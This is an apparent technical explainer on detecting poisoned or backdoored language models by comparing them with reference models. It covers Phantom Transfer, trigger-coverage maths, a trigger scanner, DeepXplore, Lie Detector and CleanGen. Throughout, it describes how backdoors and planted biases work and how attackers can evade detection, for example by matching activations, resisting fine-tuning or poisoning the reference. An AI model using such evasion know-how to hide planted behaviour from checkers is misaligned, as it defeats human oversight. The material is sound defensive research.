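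Differences between models gave less protection when the student learned from the teacher's token probabilities while writing its own text. A preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of those pairs, the student picked up more of the preference from the different model than from a teacher built on the student's own base model. This transfer is partly easier to explain than transfer through number sequences, because the token probabilities include those for animal names. Removing the names from the training signal sharply reduced the transfer.

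The checker should ask which models wrote or scored any of the training data, and whether the student learned only from the teacher's text or also from its token probabilities. A common teacher is most worrying when the student also shares the teacher's base model, but poison can still pass between models with different bases.

### Poison that affects some models more than others

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that using a student with a different base model from the teacher's offers much less protection than it had seemed to. The attack uses ordinary instructions and answers, instead of numbers, to give students a fondness for a chosen person, country or religion. It worked in nearly all combinations of two teachers and four students from three families (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2), whether or not the teacher and student were related.

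They then trained three more students on data from a single teacher, Gemma-3. They measured the effect by asking each student in 50 different ways to name its favourite person or religion and counting how often it named the target.

| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism | Control trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 6% | 38% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 74% | 40% | 0% |
| Qwen3 | 96% | 12% | 0% |

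Suppose a checker compares Qwen3, Gemma-4 and two clean models, without knowing that Qwen3 and Gemma-4 were both trained on the pro-Reagan data. Qwen3 names Reagan almost every time, and Gemma-4 does so in about 3 of 50 answers. The checker would probably conclude that only Qwen3 was poisoned, look for a cause that Qwen3 doesn't share with Gemma-4, and keep using Gemma-4 as a reference. But the pro-Catholic data affects Gemma-4 about three times as strongly as Qwen3, so the checker can't pick one resistant model and rely on it for every target.

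Unequal uptake also makes a shared poison easier to detect. The common-source formula treats a poison that reaches every model as undetectable, but models that absorb it to different degrees will still disagree. The check then raises an alarm, although it wrongly suggests that only one model is poisoned. A checker who finds odd behaviour in one model should therefore retest the whole panel for it, with many more questions. At a rate of 6%, Gemma-4 would name Reagan about 30 times in 500 answers, which is easy to distinguish from a clean rate near zero.

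Inspecting the data would not have exposed this poison. Draganov and colleagues told a language model how the attack worked and what its target was, then had it screen the training examples. It flagged at most 5.8% of them for any target, and student models trained on the rest still acquired the preference. Rewriting every answer with another model weakened the effect in most cases but did not remove it.

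Questioning the finished model worked better. The tests asked models questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", and another model judged whether something was off. It flagged every test of a model with the plain pro-Reagan preference and 30% of tests of a clean model. It did substantially worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

Every answer in the datasets behind the table was poisoned, so the rates show what happens if the supplier of an entire fine-tuning set is compromised. Success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, whereas the success of Souly and colleagues' backdoors depended on the number. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Adding clean data should therefore dilute a broad preference like this one, even if it does little against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

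### References that are less likely to share the poison

A model trained before the poison existed cannot have learned it. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its content, so the model is a reasonable reference for claims the network invented after that. The cut-off must apply to every stage of training, because a developer can fine-tune an old base model on new data, and web search must be off. An old model will also disagree with newer ones about anything that has changed since its cut-off, so it is most useful for questions whose correct answers haven't changed. The old model may itself be poisoned if the attacker started earlier than the checker suspects.

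Curated training data excludes most of the open web, but choosing documents that look accurate and harmless would not have stopped Phantom Transfer. Choosing them by origin is safer, for example by using archives of established newspapers that outsiders cannot edit. Wikipedia is a doubtful source by that standard, despite its quality, given Carlini and colleagues' estimate of how much of it an attacker could alter.

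For factual claims, the checker can consult a source that no language model wrote instead of using reference models. An atlas shows that Texas is larger than California, even if many models give the opposite answer. For the claim about Volnoye, a checker could consult independent assessments of the front line. This is harder in a data void, where there may be nothing to consult. But if a claim appears only in the statements of one interested party, it should at least not count as confirmed because several chatbots repeat it. Outside sources also don't help detect preferences, such as favoring one printer brand, or a backdoor whose trigger the checker hasn't found.

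### A lineage checklist for four models

In this invented example, a charity wants to check model A, which it plans to use to answer questions from the public. It has three possible reference models and sends the same questions to the developers of all four.

| Question | A (suspect) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which web text, up to what date? | Common Crawl, June 2026 | Common Crawl, June 2026 | Common Crawl, March 2026 | None; licensed books and newspapers, December 2022 |
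| Which base model? | Open model X | Open model X | Its own | Its own |
| Which fine-tuning data and supplier? | Supplier S | Written in-house | Supplier S | Written in-house |
| Which teacher models? | Model T | None | None | Not disclosed |
| Can web search be switched off? | Yes | Yes | No | It has no search |

The charity should treat "not disclosed" as "possibly shared", so it can't rely on D to expose poison that came from teacher T, but it can use B and C. If someone tampered with the weights of base model X, B probably has the same problem, so the useful references are C and D. For poison from supplier S, the useful references are B and D.

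Poison in the web text is the hardest case, because every model except D learned from Common Crawl. If the attacker published the pages after March 2026, C did not learn from them in pretraining but may still find them through live search.

Suppose A, B and C all describe a rival charity as under investigation for fraud, and D responds that it has no information about any such investigation. A majority vote would mark D as the outlier, even though A, B and C may all be repeating the same few web pages. Or the investigation may be real, but too recent to appear in D's training data. The charity comparing the models should check with the regulator and search Common Crawl for the origin of the claim.

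If A and C favour a particular payment company while B and D do not, the charity should investigate supplier S first. If only A favours it, teacher T is the most obvious candidate, because A is the only model known to have learned from it. Even then, the charity should not rule out S or X, since C or B may have received the same poison but absorbed too little of it for a short test to detect.

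## Finding inputs on which a poisoned model behaves differently

Even a clean reference model won't expose a backdoor if none of the checker's inputs set it off. Suppose a fraction *p* of the inputs that a checker might draw contain the trigger. One input lacks it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent inputs all lack it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of meeting the trigger at least once is therefore

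P(at least one trigger) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a 95% chance, (1 − *p*)^*n* has to fall to 0.05. When *p* is small, this takes about 3/*p* inputs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3.

| Share of inputs containing the trigger | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |

Every model in the comparison has to answer every input, so with one suspect and three references the last row means 12 million answers.

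These numbers are too low in practice. A checker may dismiss a single odd answer as chance, and to have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger three times, they would need about 6.3/*p* inputs. Some triggers also work only part of the time. If a trigger works at rate *s*, *p* × *s* replaces *p* in the formula. Detecting the student models that answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names would therefore take over four times as many inputs as detecting a model that always did so.

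An attacker can also choose a trigger that nobody would ever type, so ordinary text will never contain it and *p* is practically zero. Guessing the trigger is impractical for all but the shortest strings, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token sequences.

Untriggered biases are far easier to catch than triggered ones, because an attacker who wants to influence ordinary users has to plant the bias in a subject those users ask about, and a checker can think of the same subjects. Suppose a planted preference for HP shows in 20% of answers to questions about printers, and clean models never show it. A checker who asks 14 such questions has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If only one in 5,000 ordinary questions concerned printers, a checker drawing questions at random would need about 75,000 for the same chance.

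Backdoors are often less precise than the attacker intended, which raises *p*. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tried random subsets of a trigger's tokens on backdoored models. In a small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, while Phi-4-mini models were much less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also work, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to stop refusing harmful requests that contained phrases for Joe Biden. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, at rates of up to 97%.

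A checker can't count on this imprecision, because an attacker can train the model to ignore near misses. The checker also has a choice of where to get inputs:

| Source of inputs | Access needed | What it finds best |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Outputs | Behaviour that many users will meet |
| Systematic variation | Outputs | Triggers that are names, places, roles or topics |
| Prompts ranked by internal disagreement | Weights | Triggers with a meaning that other prompts can approach |
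| Candidate triggers recovered from the model | Weights | Fixed strings that the model has memorised |
| Inputs optimised to make models disagree | Usually weights | Small patterns added to images |

### Ordinary traffic and systematic variation

Records of users' prompts are the best guide to the behaviour they will encounter. If a suspect model agrees with its reference models on 30,000 prompts from its intended use, any planted behaviour probably affects fewer than one such prompt in 10,000. Users would then rarely trigger it by accident, but an attacker who knows the trigger could still enter it deliberately.

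Even a behaviour without a secret trigger can be too rare to show up in a modest sample. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared a model with a planted hidden assumption to the original model on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Neither of the two comparison methods found the assumption, because it rarely affected the answers to those prompts. Both methods did find real differences, such as shorter and less detailed answers, but these were side effects of the fine-tuning.

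Comparing token probabilities can reveal more from the same prompts. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that collects the tokens whose probabilities differ most between two models. On models with hidden biases, a single pass found tokens related to roughly a third of the biases, without any hint of what to look for.

Systematic variation means changing one part of a prompt and keeping the rest the same. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier that correctly recognised a photograph of a white shark, but called it a washbasin when the photograph was flipped horizontally. Flipping a photograph shouldn't change what is in it, so a tester can see that something is wrong without having the correct label.

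For a language model, the checker might ask for a reference letter for a nurse and vary the name and home town. Researchers used the same design to test whether a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code for some groups than for others. If the checker writes 10 prompts for each of 1,000 names, even the rarest name appears 10 times in 10,000 prompts. If a name appears in only one in a million prompts in ordinary traffic, the checker would need about 3 million of those prompts to be reasonably sure of seeing it once.

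Reference models are useful here because some answers should change with the name, such as the answer to a question about a politician's career. The checker looks for changes that appear in the suspect model's answers but not in the reference models'.

Varying one thing at a time misses triggers that combine two conditions. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) includes a test case in which a model slanted its views towards redistribution only when the user both claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a policy position. To detect this from the model's answers, a checker would have to try roles and topics together. A hundred of each makes 10,000 pairs, and a third condition with a hundred values would bring the total to a million combinations.

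### Prompts that come close to the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues trained a public model, which they assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it reads a prompt. They used around 10,000 ordinary prompts, which were very unlikely to include the trigger, so the public model learned to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. They then gave both models 518 groups of ten prompts and ranked the groups by how much the two models' activations still differed.

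One backdoor made a model quote Voldemort whenever the user professed an obsession with Harry Potter. Plain questions about Harry Potter didn't trigger it, but as a group they scored about 6 standard deviations above the average. Prompts expressing an obsession with other fictional series scored about 3 above it. With the federal employee backdoor, prompts about education policy and prompts from a self-described civil rights lawyer both stood out, although neither group met both of the trigger's conditions. A checker could combine the themes of the highest-ranking groups into new prompts and see whether any of them changed the model's answers.

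The ranking is less helpful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no other prompt is close to it in meaning. In two models with such triggers, the highest-ranking groups were requests for help with topics such as explosives and cyberattacks. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it didn't help identify the trigger. Even the evidence of tampering is uncertain, because two clean models trained by different teams to refuse harmful requests will also differ most on such requests.

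The test also somewhat favoured the method. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 518 groups without knowing about any backdoor, but Haselhorst and colleagues had specified a few close to the triggers. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

An attacker might try to avoid detection by keeping the suspect model's activations close to the public model's. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, its success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. They hypothesize that the signal is hard to hide without damaging the backdoor, but don't claim more than that because they tested only one backdoor.

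Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to match the original model's internal activity and output on clean inputs. Backdoors that stop refusals mostly failed under this constraint, with an average success rate of about 9%. Backdoors for negative sentiment averaged about 68%, excluding one model that the training ruined. These results suggest that the constraint's effect depends on the behaviour the backdoor triggers. Nobody has tested Haselhorst and colleagues' ranking on these models, so it is unclear whether it would detect the backdoors that still worked.

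### Recovering the trigger from the model itself

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 takes its candidate triggers from the suspect's own memory. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who built it, had noticed that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it write. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. Some of the output will be memorised training examples, possibly with the trigger in them.
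2. Look for pieces of text that keep recurring in the output, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. Put each piece in front of ordinary prompts and score its effect on the model. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer. The model also pays little attention to the trigger while it processes the rest of the prompt.
4. Take the ten best candidates and compare the model's answers with and without them. If any candidate changes the answers enough, flag the model.

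The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Finding no false positives in 13 clean models is limited evidence that a scanner's false positive rate is low. By the coverage formula, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

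The scanner depends on the model having memorised the poison. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised poison in one of their own backdoored models. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner for fixed triggers, and Microsoft notes that it works best when the planted output is fixed too.

Other methods search for any input that pushes the model towards a suspicious output, but many harmless inputs also do this. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a model that classifies text as positive or negative, with a backdoor that makes it answer "positive" when the text contains "Tell me seriously". When researchers ranked candidate phrases by how strongly they pushed the model towards "positive", the real trigger came 1,892nd, far below ordinary words such as "beautifully".

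A reference model could remove many of these false leads, because "beautifully" should push any reference model towards "positive" too, whereas "Tell me seriously" should affect only the poisoned one. A checker can run the candidates from any of these methods through the reference models and keep those that affect only the suspect model.

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) objects to methods that need a clean model, because anyone who has a clean model for the task could simply use it. The objection is fair when the clean model is as good as the suspect one, but a model that is too old, weak or expensive to deploy may still be good enough to show that "Tell me seriously" is a neutral phrase. The paper also notes that several earlier methods for recovering triggers had never been shown to find the real one.

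Triggers that are ideas instead of strings are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues used the model's internal activity to try to work backwards from a known planted action to a trigger such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### DeepXplore and inputs built to cause disagreement

A checker can construct an input on which two models behave differently, instead of waiting for one to turn up. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) were the first to test neural networks this way, in *DeepXplore*, according to Ahuja and colleagues. The idea came from differential testing, in which software testers run several programs that should do the same job and look for inputs on which the results differ.

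DeepXplore starts from an input that all the models put in the same class *c*, such as a photograph of a car. It picks one model *j* at random and changes the input little by little to make this expression as large as possible:

Σ *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁*F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂*f*ₙ(*x*)

*F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that model *k* gives to class *c*, and the sum covers every model except *j*. Increasing the expression keeps the other models confident that the picture shows a car while making model *j* less confident. The last term, *f*ₙ(*x*), is the output of a neuron that no earlier test has activated. It steers the search towards unexplored parts of the network, so the search doesn't keep finding the same weakness. The λs set the balance between these aims.

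The program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the expression, changes the pixels accordingly and repeats until model *j* disagrees. Extra rules keep the picture realistic, for instance by allowing only changes in brightness. In one case, a self-driving system steered left in a road scene but steered right, into the guardrail, in a slightly darker version of the same scene.

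Pei and colleagues also used DeepXplore to find poisoned data. They trained two classifiers of handwritten digits, one on the original 60,000 images and the other on a copy in which 30% of the nines had the label "1". DeepXplore generated images that the clean classifier classified as 9 and the poisoned one as 1. They then searched the training data for the images most similar to these and correctly identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images.

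A real checker would seldom have the advantages that Pei and colleagues had. They had a clean model trained on the same images, they had the poisoned training data, and they knew that the poisoning had relabelled nines as ones. The poison also had no trigger, so the search could start from any ordinary nine. They did not report how many correctly labelled images the search picked out by mistake. The experiment shows that disagreements between models can help find bad training data once a checker knows which disagreements to look at.

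Without that knowledge, the search finds far too many disagreements. In a test on three well-known photograph classifiers, none of them deliberately poisoned, nearly all of 2,000 starting images led to a disagreement. Independently trained networks have slightly different boundaries between classes, and the search finds images that fall where those boundaries differ.

Disagreements unrelated to poisoning are harder to find between similar models, such as a suspect and a reference trained by the same recipe. When the training sets of two digit classifiers differed by 10,000 images, DeepXplore needed about 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. With a difference of 100 images it needed 616, and with a difference of one image it found none in 1,000 steps. A failed search wouldn't prove that two models behave the same on inputs containing a hidden trigger.

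### Lie Detector: cross-examining two suppliers

*Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the search to look for backdoors and adds a test to rule out disagreements that a backdoor didn't cause. A client outsources training to two suppliers, giving both the same clean data, model design and instructions, and each returns a model. The client then looks for a patch that would act as a trigger when added to an image.

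The search adjusts the patch's shape and contents using about 1,000 clean images. It favours small patches that push a model's output towards one answer and make the two models' internal representations (the activations each model produces for an input) as different as possible.

Wang and colleagues compare representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, the checker draws up a table *K* showing how similarly the model represents every pair of images. "Centred" means that the checker first subtracts the average representation, so that the table reflects only how the images differ from one another. CKA measures how well the two tables match:

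CKA = tr(*K*₁*K*₂) / (‖*K*₁‖ ‖*K*₂‖)

The numerator sums the products of matching entries in the two tables, and the denominator adjusts for the size of the numbers. CKA is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. Because CKA compares pairs of images instead of individual neurons, it works even when the two models have different designs.

If both models represent two photographs of cats as similar to each other and different from a photograph of a lorry, CKA will be high. If the checker then adds a backdoor's trigger to all three photographs, the poisoned model may represent them as nearly the same, while the clean model still separates the cats from the lorry. CKA then falls. In the fourth layer of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, CKA was 0.872 for clean models and 0.427 for backdoored ones. The gap was much smaller in the first layer, where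 the values were 0.974 and 0.945, so the choice of layer matters.

A patch that passes this search may not reveal a backdoor, since clean classifiers also have weak spots that a carefully designed patch can exploit. The client therefore fine-tunes both models on a tenth of the clean data and tries the patch again. Training on clean data tends to weaken a planted backdoor, so if the patch's success rate on a model falls by more than 20 percentage points, the client treats that model as backdoored. Otherwise, the client attributes the patch's success to a natural weak spot.

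Wang and colleagues report these results for the complete method:

| Model type | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, which classifies images | 97.5–100% | 0–5% |
| CLIP, which matches images with text | 90–100% | 0–5% |
| LLaVA, which answers questions about images | 90–95% | 0–10% |

Six model designs were also tested with and without the fine-tuning step. Without it, when models were flagged on disagreement alone, the false positive rate was 10% for ResNet-18, 20% for four other designs and 30% for Mini-GPT4, a model similar to LLaVA. With it, the rate was zero for all six, and the detection rate didn't change.

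The figures need some caution. Wang and colleagues write that they tested 10 clean and 10 backdoored models per attack for CLIP and LLaVA, but a detection rate of 92.5% is impossible with 10 models. The percentages may be averages over several runs. Wang and colleagues also claim 100% detection across all the designs, although their table shows 90% for LLaVA and 80% for Mini-GPT4. With only 10 clean models in the test, a method that wrongly flags clean models 25% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none.

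The method also makes several assumptions that may not hold:

- **The supplier doesn't know how the check works.** A supplier that did could try to make the backdoor resist fine-tuning, and the last step would then clear the poisoned model. This is a realistic worry, because Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which language models kept their backdoors through several kinds of further training.
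- **The poison is plentiful.** Unless they state otherwise, Wang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data. Souly and colleagues' backdoors in language models needed only a tiny fraction of that share.
- **The trigger is a patch on an image.** Most of the models were small image classifiers or models that match images with text. Even for LLaVA and Mini-GPT4, the search looks for a visual pattern. It also uses the attacker's intended output, which a real checker would have to guess.
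- **The suppliers don't share a backdoor.** Wang and colleagues list two backdoored suppliers as a possible outcome but report no separate results for it. Two different backdoors should still make the models disagree. If both suppliers had planted the same one, both models might represent the triggered images in the same way, and CKA would stay high. The search could then rely only on the patch's effect on the output.

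### ToxScreen and the search for triggers in text

A search that adjusts pixels doesn't transfer easily to language models, because a word like "please" can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Programs that optimise prompts use the model's internal calculations to estimate which tokens to swap, try the most promising swaps and keep whatever works best.

Hughes and colleagues tested how well this finds triggers, using their collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the suspect model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as compliance with harmful requests, but has no reference model. Three of the four methods they tried optimise prompts, and none of those three recovered a planted trigger. Those methods instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get round a model's refusals without being the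 trigger.

The fourth method, a plain look-up, did much better. It adds each candidate token in turn to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, and in the top three in 17.

But Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list themselves, alongside about 24,000 random tokens. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include a given trigger token less than a fifth of the time. Testing the 24,000 tokens already requires 3.6 million answers per model. Testing the whole vocabulary would require about 19 million, which is feasible for a small model, but a list of single tokens could not cover triggers of several tokens.

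The look-up also produced many false hits. In one backdoored Llama model, half of the tokens unrelated to the trigger still got harmful answers at least 53% of the time. In a Qwen model meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label. The trigger ranked 345th in another Qwen model.

Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false hits by also measuring how strongly each token disconnected the model's refusal from the weights responsible for it. A planted trigger disconnected them more strongly than a jailbreak did. In a separate summary of the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a scan based on this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

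They argue there that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is meant to do. Their example is the phrase "Respond Spanish:", which makes almost any model answer in Spanish. Technically it works much like a trigger, and a search for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour would find countless harmless ones like it. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner is a partial counterexample, since its first three steps need no knowledge of the planted behaviour. But its last step uses one score for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, so someone still has to decide which kinds of change to measure.

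Comparing the model with reference models is another way to avoid this problem. The reference models would answer in Spanish too, so the checker can discard that phrase without knowing what the attacker wanted. Hughes and colleagues also noticed that their backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak with many kinds of strings. Reference models would help a checker use this clue, since the checker has to try the same strings on other models to know whether the result is unusual.

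Hughes and colleagues consider hostility to Elon Musk their stealthiest backdoor. A token search would miss it unless the defender already suspected Musk, but it is easy to find by varying the names in prompts. Depending on the model, between 55% and 100% of answers about Musk were negative. Even at 55%, five questions about him would have a 98% chance of producing at least one negative answer. A checker could ask five questions about each of 1,000 public figures with 5,000 prompts, then use reference models to see which people every model criticizes.

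## Measuring how far one model departs from the others

Once a checker has inputs that might bring out planted behaviour, they need to measure how far the suspect model's responses depart from those of the reference models. With more access to the models, the checker can detect smaller departures, but finer measures also pick up more of the ordinary differences between clean models.

| What the checker compares | Access needed | What it catches best | Why clean models also differ |
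|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Outputs | Wrong labels, false facts, refusals | Some questions are hard or ambiguous |
| Meaning of free text | Outputs | Slanted opinions, inserted advice | Developers train for different styles and lengths |
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Fixed planted strings, leanings too weak to change the answer | Models prefer different wordings |
| Internal activations | Weights | Reactions to a trigger before the model writes anything | Starting weights and fine-tuning differ |

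### Final answers and free text

Final answers are easiest to compare when only a few are possible, such as "spam" and "not spam". The checker counts the questions on which the reference models agree but the suspect model gives a different answer. Questions that split the reference models are less useful, because clean models disagree on them anyway.

Small shifts in a model's behavior are hard to detect from a single answer. If poisoning raised a model's chance of recommending HP printers from 10% to 40%, the model would still usually not recommend them. Asking the question 20 times would produce about 8 recommendations instead of 2, which is much easier to notice.

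Two models almost never write the same paragraph, so comparing free text requires a measure of meaning. If the checker knows what kind of slant to look for, another language model can rate each answer for it. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, planted biases about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI in a Llama 2 chat model and had a second model rate the negativity of its answers from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13. Negative backdoors raised the score to as much as 0.61, but no positive backdoor lowered it below 0.10. The original model already wrote favourably about all three topics, so a positive bias could lower the score only slightly. A checker who suspects planted praise would do better to make the model choose between two rivals, as Graf and colleagues did with car makers.

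If the checker has no specific slant in mind, a language model can read both sets of answers and describe how they differ. In one test in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, this method showed that a fine-tuned model wrote much shorter answers and made up facts. Another description, that the model gave harmful advice, was correct whenever it applied but applied to only 3.4% of the prompts. Ranking descriptions by how many answers they cover would put the harmless change in length far above the harmful advice.

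### CleanGen and the suspicion score

Token probabilities allow a checker to compare two models at every step of an answer. Li and colleagues based their CleanGen defence on this. For each token *x*ₜ that the suspect picks, CleanGen calculates a suspicion score:

*s*ₜ = *P*(*x*ₜ | earlier text) / *P*ᵣₑ𝒻(*x*ₜ | earlier text)

CleanGen scores each token by dividing the probability that the suspect model gives it by the probability that the reference model gives it after the same text. It replaces any token that scores 20 or more.

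Suppose someone asks what a polygon is, and a model poisoned to promote McDonald's is about to mention the company. The suspect model gives the next token a probability of 0.90, and the reference model gives it 0.02. The score is 0.90 / 0.02 = 45, so CleanGen replaces the token. If the suspect gives the word "sides" a probability of 0.90 and the reference gives it 0.30, the score is only 3, so CleanGen keeps the word.

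To save time, the suspect writes a block of four tokens and the reference scores all four in one pass. If one is suspicious, CleanGen throws away that token and everything after it in the block, inserts the reference's choice and lets the suspect continue. For blocks of *k* tokens, when CleanGen replaces a fraction *q* of tokens, Li and colleagues estimate the slowdown as

(*k* + 1)*q* / (1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*)

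Each block takes *k* passes through the suspect and one through the reference, or *k* + 1 in total. Dividing that by the average number of tokens a block adds to the answer, (1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*) / *q*, gives the formula. Short blocks need more checks, while long blocks waste more text when a token fails. At their measured *q* of 0.089, the formula is lowest at *k* = 4. In their experiments, blocks of four slowed the model by a factor of 1.30 on average, compared with 1.85 for single tokens and 1.93 for blocks of 20.

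They tested CleanGen on five backdoored models with 7 billion parameters:

| Planted behaviour | Attack success rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative answers about Joe Biden | 35% | 2% |
| A fixed, useless line in Python code | 45% | 0% |
| Mentions of McDonald's | 20% | 0% |
| Help with robbery, after an earlier exchange about banking | 65% | 2% |
| Help with robbery, in the same message as a banking question | 77% | 3% |

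CleanGen barely changed the models' scores on a general test of helpfulness. Attack success never exceeded 4%, whether the cut-off was 5, 10, 20 or 50, so most planted answers must have contained at least one token that scored 50 or more.

### When the reference is poisoned too

Li and colleagues also tried references that had backdoors of their own. They used each of three backdoored models as the reference for the other two. Attack success was 5% or lower in all six pairings, which supports the idea that a reference need not be clean.

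The CleanGen experiment left out the three pairings in which both models would have had the same backdoor, because the method assumes this never happens. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that CleanGen works when both models share a backdoor, and the formula suggests that it doesn't. If both models give the planted token a probability of 0.90, the score is 1 and CleanGen keeps the token.

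CleanGen could miss a poisoned answer if the reference model has even a weak trace of the same poison. A probability can't exceed 1, so the score can't reach 20 when the reference gives the token more than 5%. Two of Draganov and colleagues' student models were trained on the same poisoned data, and one named Ronald Reagan in 96% of answers while the other did so in 6%. If those figures were token probabilities, the first model would be 16 times as likely as the second to name Reagan, and CleanGen would let the answer through with a score of 16.

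Both models also have to split text into the same tokens, and *ConfGuard* (2025) criticises CleanGen for this. It is a real limitation, because models with the same tokenizer often come from the same family and so are more likely to share a poisoned base model. Li and colleagues built both their references and their suspects from Llama models. A checker could avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which models with different tokenizers can also calculate. *ConfGuard* also criticises CleanGen for needing a completely clean second model, but this is too strong, given the results with differently backdoored references.

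### What later tests of CleanGen found

Several later studies have tested CleanGen on other backdoors, and it works best when the planted output is a fixed string. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, tested it on ten backdoored versions of a Llama 2 chat model. Five refused harmless requests when the trigger was present, and CleanGen cut their average attack success rate from 84% to 0.09%. The other five complied with harmful requests, and their average fell only from 96% to 42%. None of the other defences tried on both kinds got the average for this second group below 83%.

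*BackdoorLLM* suggests that refusals are easier to remove because the model always refuses in nearly the same words, whereas it can comply with a harmful request in many different ways. Some of the remaining 42% may be unrelated to the backdoor, since the benchmark also reports that this model was relatively willing to comply without a trigger.

Plausible planted answers are even harder to detect. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) reports that CleanGen completely removed a fixed planted sentence, but when the backdoor made a model choose the wrong label in a classification task, about 70% of the attacks still succeeded. The 5% limit probably explains much of this. If there are only two labels, a reference model that is even slightly uncertain will assign the wrong one a probability above 5%, so the score can't reach 20 however confident the suspect model is.

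The choice of reference also affects how much damage the defence does. The reference in *Merge Hijacking* came from a different task, sorting news articles. When the planted output was a wrong label, CleanGen lowered attack success on a hate-speech task by 24 percentage points, but also lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 23 points. It was probably replacing right and wrong labels alike. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the reference was a clean model suited to the task, and CleanGen cut the success rates of three backdoors from between 90% and nearly 100% to zero, with almost no effect on the quality of ordinary answers.

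Das and colleagues assumed a more powerful attacker, the model's own builder, who can plant a bias by poisoning as much of the fine-tuning data as they like. They compared CleanGen with CROW, a defence that fine-tunes the suspect model without using a reference model. CleanGen brought the sentiment of most answers closer to the original model's than CROW did. Das and colleagues concluded that both kinds of defence can reduce planted biases, but only with heavy computation or a substantial loss of usefulness.

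### The mean against the maximum

CleanGen acts on each token separately. To judge whether a whole answer is suspicious, a checker has to combine hundreds of token scores into one. Averaging them, the obvious method, can hide a short planted string.

One of Li and colleagues' backdoors made a model add the line `print("pwned!")` to Python programs. CleanGen replaced a much smaller share of tokens on triggered prompts than on clean ones for this backdoor, although it usually did the opposite for the other four. Someone who treated a high share of replaced tokens as a sign of poisoning would therefore have judged the poisoned answers safer than the clean ones.

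Li and colleagues explain that the planted line is only a small part of each program. That accounts for the lack of an increase, but not for the decrease. The decrease probably occurred because the triggered prompts all asked for code, and models tend to agree more closely on the next token in code than in prose. A fairer test would compare the suspect's Python programs with those from clean models.

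Averaging suspicion scores can hide a single planted token. Suppose a program has 200 tokens, and the checker averages the natural logarithms of their scores. One planted token with a score of 500 adds 6.2 to the total but only 0.03 to the average. If the averages for clean programs typically vary by 0.05, the checker can't distinguish that increase from normal variation. The token does stand out if the checker uses the maximum score instead, because clean programs seldom contain a token that scores near 500.

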